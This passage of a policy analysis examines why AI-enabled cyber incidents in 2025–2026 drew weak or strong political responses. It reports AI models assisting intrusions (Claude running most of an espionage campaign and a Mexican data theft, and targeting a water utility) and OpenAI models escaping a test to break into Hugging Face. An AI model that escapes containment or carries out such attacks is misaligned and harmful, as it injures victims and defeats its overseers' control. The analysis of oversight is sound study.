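One could object that both scandals were mainly about officials' conduct, not software. No one would have gone to prison because of Horizon's bugs if prosecutors had not ignored or concealed them. The Dutch authority began wrongly accusing parents in 2005, eight years before it had the risk model, and the CAF team's odds ratio was almost twice the model's. Even Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important and underexposed part of the scandal. On this view, it is unsurprising that the scandals led to redress for the victims of officials rather than rules for algorithms.

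This is largely true of the Netherlands, where fixing the model alone would have left in place the all-or-nothing rule that caused most of the harm. It is less true of Britain, where the presumption that computers work, which is a rule about software, helped to convict people. Parliament cleared the victims in under five months but did not change the presumption.

A better explanation is that redress and regulation benefit different people. The convicted subpostmasters were identifiable and organised, and had wide public sympathy. A new rule of evidence would help future defendants, who do not yet know they will need it, while prosecutors and courts already know how it would burden them. Kingdon's model would predict reform in 2024, since the problem had attention and a proposal was ready, but politicians had much less reason to change the law of evidence than to clear the subpostmasters.

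Redress also went mainly to the victims in the story the public knew. Britain's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with support from the Post Office, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The 2024 act did not cover these cases, and the department was still reviewing them slowly in July 2026. Before Horizon, some branches used another faulty accounting program, Capture. The government has agreed to compensate its victims, but the cases that concern convictions, fewer than 30, must go through the courts. Lord Beamish told the Lords in the March debate recorded by Parallel Parliament that the Post Office opposed the first of these to reach the Court of Appeal.

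## Data theft with AI that brought little response, 2025 to 2026

The childcare and Horizon errors stayed off the political agenda partly because they took years to become public. Three later cases became public within months, but governments still did little about them. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant that could have leaked users' data. GTG-1002 was an espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude, a model made by the American AI developer Anthropic. In the third case, someone used Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to steal a very large number of records from the Mexican government.

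| | EchoLeak | GTG-1002 | Mexican government breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure lag | No known theft; five months from the flaw's discovery | About two months from Anthropic's detection of the campaign | About two months, and longer for the full scale |
| Who disclosed it | Aim Security, a start-up | Anthropic | Gambit Security, a start-up |
| Victims | None known | A few of about 30 targets, all unnamed | Nine agencies and the people in their records |
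| Political response | None apparent | Letters and one hearing in the US | Two denials in Mexico; no new law apparent |

### EchoLeak, a leak that may never have happened

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Word and Outlook, where it can read a user's emails, chats and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot send out this material without the user clicking on anything. The user could not have traced the leak afterwards. Goldman (2025) made the flaw public on June 11 in the *Fortune* article *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

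Aim told Microsoft about the flaw and chose to hold back its research for those five months, until the company had fixed it. Publishing earlier would have shown criminals a flaw they could still exploit. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, thought five months was very long for such a repair and blamed the delay partly on how new the problem was. Fast disclosure is usually better for victims, except when the flaw hasn't been fixed.

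Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Because there was no known theft, breach laws did not require the company to notify anyone. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft published its security notice purely for transparency.

EchoLeak was therefore a near miss. Near misses with AI often go unrecorded, but this one is listed as critical in security engineers' public catalogue of software flaws. The entry gave engineers the information they needed, and no hearing, bill or rule appears to have followed. Gruss warned that other companies' products could have the same weakness because it came from the basic design of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A warning of future harm can satisfy Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but this warning came from a company that sells protection for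 AI agents, and the only confirmed example had already been fixed.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In mid-September it had detected a group, which it called GTG-1002, using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies around the world, and got into a small number of them.

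The small human role was new. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, while human operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as presenting public information as a stolen secret.

Only Anthropic's own monitoring detected the campaign. The company investigated for ten days, banned the accounts, and told the authorities and affected organisations. It published its report about seven weeks later. No breach law required the report, because the stolen data belonged to other organisations and Anthropic had only supplied the tool. Anthropic did not name the victims. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), it also released no technical traces that outsiders could check, and independent researchers disputed its account for that reason.

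The report made front pages, and Congress reacted quickly. Within two weeks, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) announced a hearing. On December 2, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, urging him to keep coordinating with Congress. Two House subcommittees held the hearing on December 17.

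### What Congress did with the hearing

The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, and one of its four witnesses ran a company that sells quantum-resistant encryption. But IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reported that members concentrated on Anthropic's findings. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chaired the hearing, told members, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed."

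The House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows members connecting the attack to causes they already had. Seth Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, both Democrats, used it to criticise President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Thanedar also defended skilled immigration and asked for a ten-year extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was about to expire. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, spent his second turn on how much electricity data centres use. This fits Birkland's later view of large events as symbols.

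The committee's announcement of the hearing also mentioned two cybersecurity bills by Ogles. One would renew grants to state and local governments, and the other would create a task force on hackers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Both bills predated Anthropic's report by months.

Regulation of AI companies came up only briefly. Magaziner asked what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate guardrails. A Google vice president described the company's voluntary security framework in response, and Magaziner's time ran out. Luttrell thought the technology was moving too fast for Congress to regulate. Dale Strong of Alabama asked what the Department of Homeland Security could see when someone misused an AI tool. Logan Graham, Anthropic's witness, did not know, but said companies should have ways to share such information with the government.

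Strong asked about the gap that had made Congress dependent on Anthropic's decision to publish, but members treated Graham as a helpful expert, and Ogles thanked Anthropic for its report. In contrast, committees had asked the heads of ChoicePoint and Equifax how they had let the thieves in.

### The theft from nine Mexican agencies

The Mexican theft began in late December 2025, days after the hearing. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found it while testing new ways to observe hackers' online activity. The evidence included a long, publicly accessible record of the attacker's conversations with Claude. The case therefore came to light because the attacker had been careless, not because an agency had reported a theft.

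Gambit announced its findings in late February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes a theft of 150 gigabytes that included voter records, civil registry files, government employees' login details and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit published a technical report on April 10, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. By then the number of agencies known to be affected had reached nine, and the stolen records included 15.5 million vehicle registrations.

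These totals count records, not people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million tax records must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. The theft could still have affected most adults. The stolen data also included especially sensitive files, such as records of domestic violence victims.

Claude at first warned the attacker about apparent malicious intent and occasionally refused later requests, but it ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's prohibited requests, but Gambit said ChatGPT had given useful advice.

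The Mexican authorities did not confirm the theft:

- **The national electoral institute** said it had found no breach or unauthorised access in recent months.
- **The state of Jalisco** denied that anyone had breached its systems and said the attack had affected only federal networks.
- **The national digital agency** said that cybersecurity was a priority but did not comment on the breaches.
- **The federal tax authority**, which held the largest set of records, did not immediately respond.

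Officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public bodies, but nobody has established that this breach was among them. Jalisco's denial is hard to reconcile with Gambit's evidence. According to the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026), the attacker had gained administrative control of the infrastructure behind the state's computer systems. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), from the OECD's AI incident monitor, recorded the theft as having happened.

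Mexico's new cybersecurity policy predated the theft. The security company Recorded Future (2026) reports that the government published a national plan for 2025 to 2030 on December 4, 2025. The plan sets benchmarks for progress but does not itself create a legal framework. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, from Mexico Business News, reports that the theft increased pressure on the authorities to adopt stricter access controls, which would not have required a law about AI.

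Another breach had already taken up some of the public's attention. In late January, a criminal group called Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes of data from federal, state and party organisations. TV Azteca's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* (2026) put the number of people affected at more than 36 million and listed the tax authority among the victims. A month later, Mexicans learned from a foreign start-up that somebody might have taken their tax records in a separate attack. This attack hardly met Birkland's condition that a focusing event be rare, and anyone who suffered fraud afterwards would have had trouble telling which theft had caused it.

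### Damage, victims and blame

None of the three cases did damage that the public could see. They caused no fuel shortages, and Gambit did not know what, if anything, the thief had done with the identities. The Mexican theft came closest to physical harm at Monterrey's water utility. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites a report by Dragos, an industrial security company, that the attackers had not set out to reach the utility's control systems, but Claude identified them as a valuable target and planned an attempt to break in, which failed.

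The lack of visible damage helps explain the weak overall response, but a warning can get attention before any damage occurs. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Although no disaster had happened, House members asked the National Cyber Director for a plan to handle the flood of newly discovered flaws, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta. Their main example was the Mythos announcement. President Trump later signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI, according to *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026).

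Who the victims were probably mattered more. After ChoicePoint, a member of Congress could say how many people in her state were at risk, but no member could name a victim of GTG-1002. Members still called it an attack on the United States because the attackers were Chinese. That gave them a reason to hold a hearing, even though they had no constituents with a complaint.

In the Mexican case, the victims lived in Mexico, but the AI companies were based in the United States. Congress could have questioned Anthropic and OpenAI, but no American voter had lost any data. Mexican politicians represented the victims but had much less power over the two companies. They could have required better security from Mexico's own agencies, but the agencies were disputing the breach or saying nothing about it. Governments don't always react this way to their own breaches. California announced the Teale intrusion,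 and the Biden administration issued an executive order because of SolarWinds.

Who was blamed seems to have determined the kind of response. If a hostile state has misused an American product, the obvious remedies are sanctions, export controls and better defences. Graham told the subcommittees that nobody had compromised Claude's code or infiltrated Anthropic. After GTG-1002, the law and policy site Just Security presented its proposals partly as a way to strengthen America's technical lead over China. In Mexico there was no foreign government to blame. Gambit did not think one was involved, and accounts differ on whether the thief was one person or a small group.

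Having others to blame explains why few politicians proposed rules for AI developers after these thefts, but not why they also did little about the attackers or the agencies' security. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Comparing the thefts with that incident gives some support to the blame explanation, because the incident had no outside attacker to blame.

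### Whether an authoritative source decides the matter

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests another explanation, that much of the difference in attention came from how the incidents were presented. In July the AI companies themselves, which policymakers regard as authorities, stressed that the incidents mattered. Its author was surprised that the July incident surprised anyone, since earlier cases had already shown that AI could run most of an attack, get out of a test environment and steal data on a huge scale. If those dangers were not new, novelty can't explain the attention.

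The neglected cases had no such messenger. The details of the Mexican theft came from Gambit and other little-known security companies, and Anthropic never published a dedicated report on it, as it had for GTG-1002. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attacker to be automated from start to finish, but only a few specialist outlets covered it. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped from a test environment, but did so inside a 244-page technical document. The essay concludes that people have to create warning shots deliberately, by building systems that find important incidents and explain them well.

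GTG-1002 shows that an authoritative source isn't enough to produce a rule. A leading AI company disclosed the incident in a dedicated report, it involved a hostile state, and it received front-page coverage, but the response ended with a hearing. According to the author, the incident was all but forgotten in the new year.

Strong evidence may still help an incident reach the agenda, but it doesn't explain why Congress held a hearing on GTG-1002 and apparently none on the Mexican theft. AI did most of the work in both, about three-quarters of it in Mexico. The Mexican theft was much larger and, as Check Point Research points out, left a forensic record, while the only evidence for GTG-1002 was Anthropic's own account.

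The comparison is imperfect because GTG-1002 also had a Chinese culprit and probably some American victims. Mythos allows a better comparison because the company, the model and the month were the same. The headline announcement about its hacking skills drew a letter from Congress, while the escape attempts described in the long document got almost no notice. But a model that can find flaws in everybody's software also affects more people than one that escapes from a laboratory and does little harm.

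Gambit and Aim had another disadvantage: both had something to sell. Gambit released its Mexican findings on the day it announced its public launch and $61 million in funding. A legislator with no technical staff might reasonably have wondered how much of the story was advertising. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, and its report recommended using AI for defence, but it was also admitting that its own product had helped the attackers, which is easier to believe than a warning about somebody else's product.

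An authoritative source can also influence which remedy politicians prefer. Anthropic wrote the first account of GTG-1002 and presented AI as both the danger and the best defence. Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the full House committee, also argued in an interview that if attackers used AI then defenders should too. A company that discloses its own incident can alert the government to it and, in the same document, make regulation seem less necessary. Private companies were also the sources for SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, but those companies did not make the tools that the attackers used.

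The essay does not attribute everything to presentation and notes that the OpenAI incident was also more serious than Anthropic's. Timing may also have mattered. At the December hearing, LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, brought up a recent executive order by Trump against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. In Kingdon's terms, the problem briefly gained attention while the politics stream ran against regulation. By mid-2026, Bracy was describing a shift from a "regulatory winter" to a possible spring. Simon MacDougall of the company ZoomInfo told the conference Bracy covered that the biggest shock does not always lead to new rules, because timing, public pressure and the combination of several shocks also matter. GTG-1002 may have contributed to the later reaction even though it did not itself produce a rule.

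### A rising count in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 breach statistics began to provide an indicator of the problem. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Many of these attacks are thought to have involved AI.

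Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). *Newsweek* reported that the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

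The rise in AI attacks has so far had much less political effect than the steep rise in COVID-19 cases, which made the pandemic dominate the agenda in 2020. The British and American agencies issued warnings and advice, but no new law or binding rule appears to have followed by early December. Two months is a short time for a legislature to act, and hospitals were not filling up as they had in 2020.

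The British agency's advice may also have made new AI rules seem less urgent. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This advice is useful to companies, but it makes the problem look like poor maintenance. In the United States, the government still focused on foreign rivals. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that it was "buying time for our systems to become more secure" and spoke of keeping the technology away from adversaries, CyberScoop reported.

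Two older proposals, the ten-year extension that Thanedar had requested and the federal reporting rule for infrastructure companies, were still pending in November 2026. AI attacks had become the industry's main argument for the extension.

The Japanese count is a limited measure of AI misuse because it records unauthorised access by any method, and a single intrusion at a shared supplier could produce reports from many of its customers. Investigators often can't tell from a victim's network whether a person or an AI agent chose each step. In Mexico they could, because the attacker had left the conversations with Claude exposed. AI developers hold such records for attacks that use their services, but nobody holds them centrally when attackers run a freely available model on their own computers.

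## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the political response

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public could not see any of this and learned of it only because the companies chose to publish statements.

The breach still drew much more political attention than the AI data thefts of the previous months. Over the next five months, members of Congress sent letters, opened an investigation and proposed more than half a dozen AI safety bills. Congress had passed none of them by December 4. The breach also influenced some of the bills less than their timing suggests.

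### How the breach became public

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, saying in a July 16 blog post that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. Nobody had yet named the company behind the agent. Four days later, TechRadar was still covering the incident as a new type of cyberattack, in *This one was different from anything we had handled before* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible for the breach. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and by the next day it was international news. Fatimah (2026) compiled *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* for the German broadcaster DW from three news agencies' reports.

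Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and OpenAI's statement mainly added who was responsible. The attack had been a story for security professionals while the agent was unidentified, but it became a political story once people knew that the maker of ChatGPT had lost control of its own models during a test. The official responses all came after OpenAI's statement.

That statement was voluntary, though state law may have required OpenAI to tell officials about the breach in confidence. But silence would have been risky. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and was already reconstructing it when OpenAI's staff got in touch, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI was less open about an incident in May, when its models broke into a German website. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about that incident for weeks and "kept it under wraps", according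 to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026).

OpenAI's announcement also led other companies to look for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its records and found three cases it had not detected, in which its models had escaped a test and broken into outside systems. Meta disclosed another case on August 6. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, Anthropic's incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, but nobody outside the company would have known about them without the review.

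The disclosures left the companies in control of most of the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, so outsiders could not yet calculate how long the companies had taken to disclose it. Executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not answer journalists' questions during the company's investigation. OpenAI published a technical report in late August. The evaluation group METR published an independent one, but Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri later complained that OpenAI had given the outside investigators too little information and too few resources.

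### The response from July to December

| Date in 2026 | Response |
| --- | --- |
| July 23 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| August 3 | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee call OpenAI in for a briefing; fifteen Republican state attorneys general tell it to preserve its data |
| September 3 | Two House members introduce the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| September 9 and 10 | Hawley opens an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asks OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information on its models |
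| September 15 | Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on their AI evaluation bill |
| September 29 | Two senators say that bipartisan talks are at a standstill |
| October | The White House sets up a Super Intelligence Force |
| Early December | Congress has three major bills on the most advanced AI models before it |

Politicians treated OpenAI more harshly than they had treated Anthropic after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. The chairman of the December 2025 hearing had thanked Anthropic for its report. The attorneys general now called OpenAI's breach "unprecedented and alarming" and accused the company of releasing an experimental AI without reasonable controls. The House subcommittee's leaders questioned how carefully OpenAI secured and monitored its tests. Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue" (Kapko,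 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI had tried to present the breach partly as a reason to give defenders better AI tools, as Anthropic had done after GTG-1002. The argument helped OpenAI much less, probably because there was no Chinese hacker to blame.

However, the first responses were scattered. Sabin (2026) wrote in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* on September 3 that Washington had been slow to react. That same week, American officials urged other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. Irwin reported on September 4 that Congress was busy with other matters and that the Senate would be in recess until September 14.

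Activity increased sharply in the second week of September. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. On September 14, Senate majority leader John Thune told reporters that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). President Trump took the opposite view, posting the same day that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax.

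The talks then stalled. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass his bill for a "kill switch" that AI companies, rather than the government, would control. He wanted to use unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. No law followed. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, quoted Kennedy saying that passing any broader AI bill before the elections "would be impossible".

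Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were negotiating for the two parties, had not reached an agreement by September 29. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), they said their committee would not vote on a bill before the election.

The Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers, as it had after the ChoicePoint theft. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents. The investigation began in the summer, so the breach may have prompted it, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

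### Bills that were older than the breach

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), one of the two bills of July 23, has a drafting stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face's blog post. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, can hardly have written it in response to the breach, which nobody had yet announced. Both bills still look like a reaction to OpenAI's announcement because they came two days after it, and Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connected the act with the breach in its headline.

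The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and to report incidents. After consulting two other senior officials, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a system capable of catastrophic harm to be slowed or shut down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The bill's wording also suggests that the sponsors did not have the breach in mind. Tom's Hardware pointed out that its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so a repeat of the breach would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

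The FRONTIER Act also had an earlier version, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, according to *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US* (Djuric, 2026). Both would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and publish information about their safety practices. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors described it as a way to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while avoiding a patchwork of state laws. Their statements in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) do not mention the breach.

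| Proposal | Origin | Connection with the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Text dated July 13 | The sponsors used the breach to argue for it |
| FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft of June 4 | A House member wanted to add rules on containing models |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Introduced in 2025 | Their September letter cites AI agents that hacked public websites |
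| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced September 3 | New after the breach, and about AI agents |

The breach helped the older bills. Lieu said on August 6 that the continuing hacks made his bill more urgent, according to CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The breach also affected what some members wanted in a law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia called for a committee vote in September and for new wording on keeping models inside their test environments.

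The Stop Rogue AI Act is more plausibly a product of the breach. It would give a federal standards agency a year to write standards for using AI agents securely, such as keeping a list of every agent an organisation runs and tamper-proof records of their actions. The standards would be voluntary for most companies, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. The bill deals mainly with organisations that deploy agents, whereas the July breach began in a developer's own test.

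Legislators already had proposals, and the breach gave them a better argument and a larger audience, which is how Kingdon expected policy windows to work. But the two July bills are not evidence that the breach created a demand for regulation.

### Government action after Claude Mythos Preview

The federal government had started to change its approach in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its unusual ability to find software flaws. That spring, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the government was "finally regulating AI model deployment — sort of". Transformer is an AI policy newsletter that generally favours stronger safety rules.

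In early June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models and gave the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities. He had pulled the order at the last minute a week earlier. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that three senior officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, revived it although the adviser David Sacks opposed it.

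On June 12, the Commerce Department took more forceful action, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Lieu and Moran cited the episode in their press release introducing the kill-switch bill, but Tom's Hardware noted that the release inaccurately described the action as a government shutdown of the models.

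One of the government's strongest interventions against AI models in 2026 came a month before the Hugging Face breach. Officials used a power they already had, much as the TSA used its emergency authority over pipelines after the Colonial attack. No known disaster preceded the action, and officials were worried mainly about what such models could do.

Mythos probably did more than the breach to involve the executive branch in testing models. It also helps explain why Congress had serious bills ready in July. But it can't explain the August letters or Hawley's investigation, which are specifically about the breach. The president's September post also suggests that Mythos had not persuaded him that AI was a grave danger.

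### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post went viral. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent.

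The timing suggests that Coxon mattered a great deal. Irwin had described Congress as inattentive only four days earlier, more than six weeks after OpenAI's statement. Two days after Coxon's post, Hawley's investigation and Van Hollen's request became public. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that lawmakers appeared to be responding to his resignation as well as to the breach. Hawley's letter cited the warnings of both Coxon and Hubinger.

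Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also dates the new cooperation between the parties to the week after current and former AI company staff went public with their warnings. He writes that the warnings revived existing bills, including the kill-switch bill and the FRONTIER Act.

Other things happened in the same two weeks, though. The Senate was about to return from its recess. OpenAI had just released its technical report on the breach, and news of the German incident broke on September 4. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model but harder to monitor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI before Coxon resigned. The senators whose bill Gold described on September 10 had presumably been negotiating for more than two days.

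The resignation and the breach also depended on each other. Coxon gave politicians a person to quote and a reason to act quickly, but his prediction was easy to dismiss as speculation. The breach had already happened, and Hawley and Blumenthal used it as evidence when they wrote that recent hacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer systems.

Like the television drama about the Horizon scandal, Coxon's post revealed no major new incident, but its warning reached a great many people at the same time. If he had resigned a year earlier, before any model was known to have escaped from a test and attacked a company, the post would probably have had less effect. Without the resignation, the breach might have led to little more than that summer's letters and bills.

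### The midterm elections

At first, the November congressional elections made legislation harder to pass. House Democrats had been reluctant since June to give Republicans a success before the election. In mid-September, Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after Election Day. News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) reported on September 28 that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

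The parties also disagreed about preemption, the question that had blocked a federal data breach law for two decades. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which many Democrats found unacceptable. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Democrats began publishing their own proposals in early October, partly because they feared Republicans would push a bill through between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

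Campaign money had already shifted in favour of regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict AI rules, had started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that funds supporting AI safety rules had become important spenders. The breach may have contributed to this shift, but so may the unpopularity of data centres and worries about jobs and children.

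Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. As of December, none of the three main bills before Congress would override stronger state laws. The change from the June draft probably reflects the balance of power more than the breach, since nothing about the breach implied that states should keep their own rules. Democrats may still fail to pass a law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which will require some Republican support, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

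By November, politicians also had a newer reason for alarm. A report suggested that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's own AI development, and some experts feared that AI systems might soon be able to build their successors without human help. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) records that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act added that prospect as a category of catastrophic risk. A report commissioned by California's governor proposed letting the state cap such development and order emergency shutdowns. These proposals respond to a danger that the Hugging Face breach did not involve.

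### What polls can and cannot show

Polls do not show how much the breach changed public opinion, because pollsters asked different questions before and after it. Before July, the Institute for Family Studies found that 89 percent of Trump voters and 95 percent of Harris voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the technology industry's growth, according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*. Another survey found that only 26 percent of Americans supported building AI data centres, the lowest share among 15 large economies.

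In December, Transformer published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Earlier figures show that voters in both parties already wanted limits on technology companies, at least to protect children, so the poll alone can't show that the summer's events changed their views. A person can also want safer chatbots for teenagers without having an opinion on whether a model might escape from a laboratory. Reliably separating the effects of the breach from those of Coxon's resignation would require polls that asked the same question about losing control of AI in June, August and late September.

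### How well the breach fits Birkland's definition

| Birkland's condition | The July 2026 breach |
| --- | --- |
| Sudden | Yes, for people outside the two companies |
| Rare | It seemed so at first, but similar cases followed within weeks |
| Harmful, or reveals future harm | Little known damage, but a clear warning |
| Concentrated on a place or group | Mainly one company, with few sympathetic victims |
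| Known to policymakers and the public together | Yes, once the companies announced it |

The breach comes closer to the definition of a focusing event than most silent failures do because it was disclosed. Until July 16, only a few employees knew about it. The announcements made it sudden for everyone else, and politicians learned of it from the same statements as voters. OpenAI still had a head start because it could investigate before publishing the first account of what its models had done.

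The later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta appear to have strengthened the breach's effect in the short term, rather than making such incidents seem ordinary, as data breach letters now do. Lieu used them to argue that his bill could not wait. Kingdon had observed the same pattern with plane crashes. If companies disclose an escaped model every week for several years, Birkland's suspicion that frequent events have less effect may prove right.

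As a focusing event, the breach was weakest in the visible harm it caused. Hugging Face was the main victim, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for cooperating, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's models had also used a few accounts on other services. No member of Congress could point to thousands of constituents who had lost their data.

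The breach still reached the agenda because of what it revealed about future harm, as the first few human cases of avian influenza had in Congress. The story was also easy to understand. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that incidents like this one got through to politicians partly because they sounded like science fiction coming true, whereas graphs of AI capabilities mean little to people who know nothing about computers.

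The breach did little visible harm, which may still have made it easier to put off a law. In November the forecaster Nate Silver predicted, with medium confidence, that attitudes would shift very rapidly after one major AI disruption to a system such as banking or aviation. He was describing a conventional focusing event, and he evidently didn't think the Hugging Face breach had been one on that scale. Solender notes that the big bipartisan laws of 2021 and 2022 followed the COVID-19 pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Those crises killed people or stopped the government's work in full view of the country.

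### What reached the agenda and what became a rule

The first two of the four questions have fairly clear answers. Both companies' security teams noticed the breach, and it reached the agenda within days of OpenAI's statement. The breach did not produce a federal law. Trump's testing order and the June export controls came earlier, so neither resulted from it.

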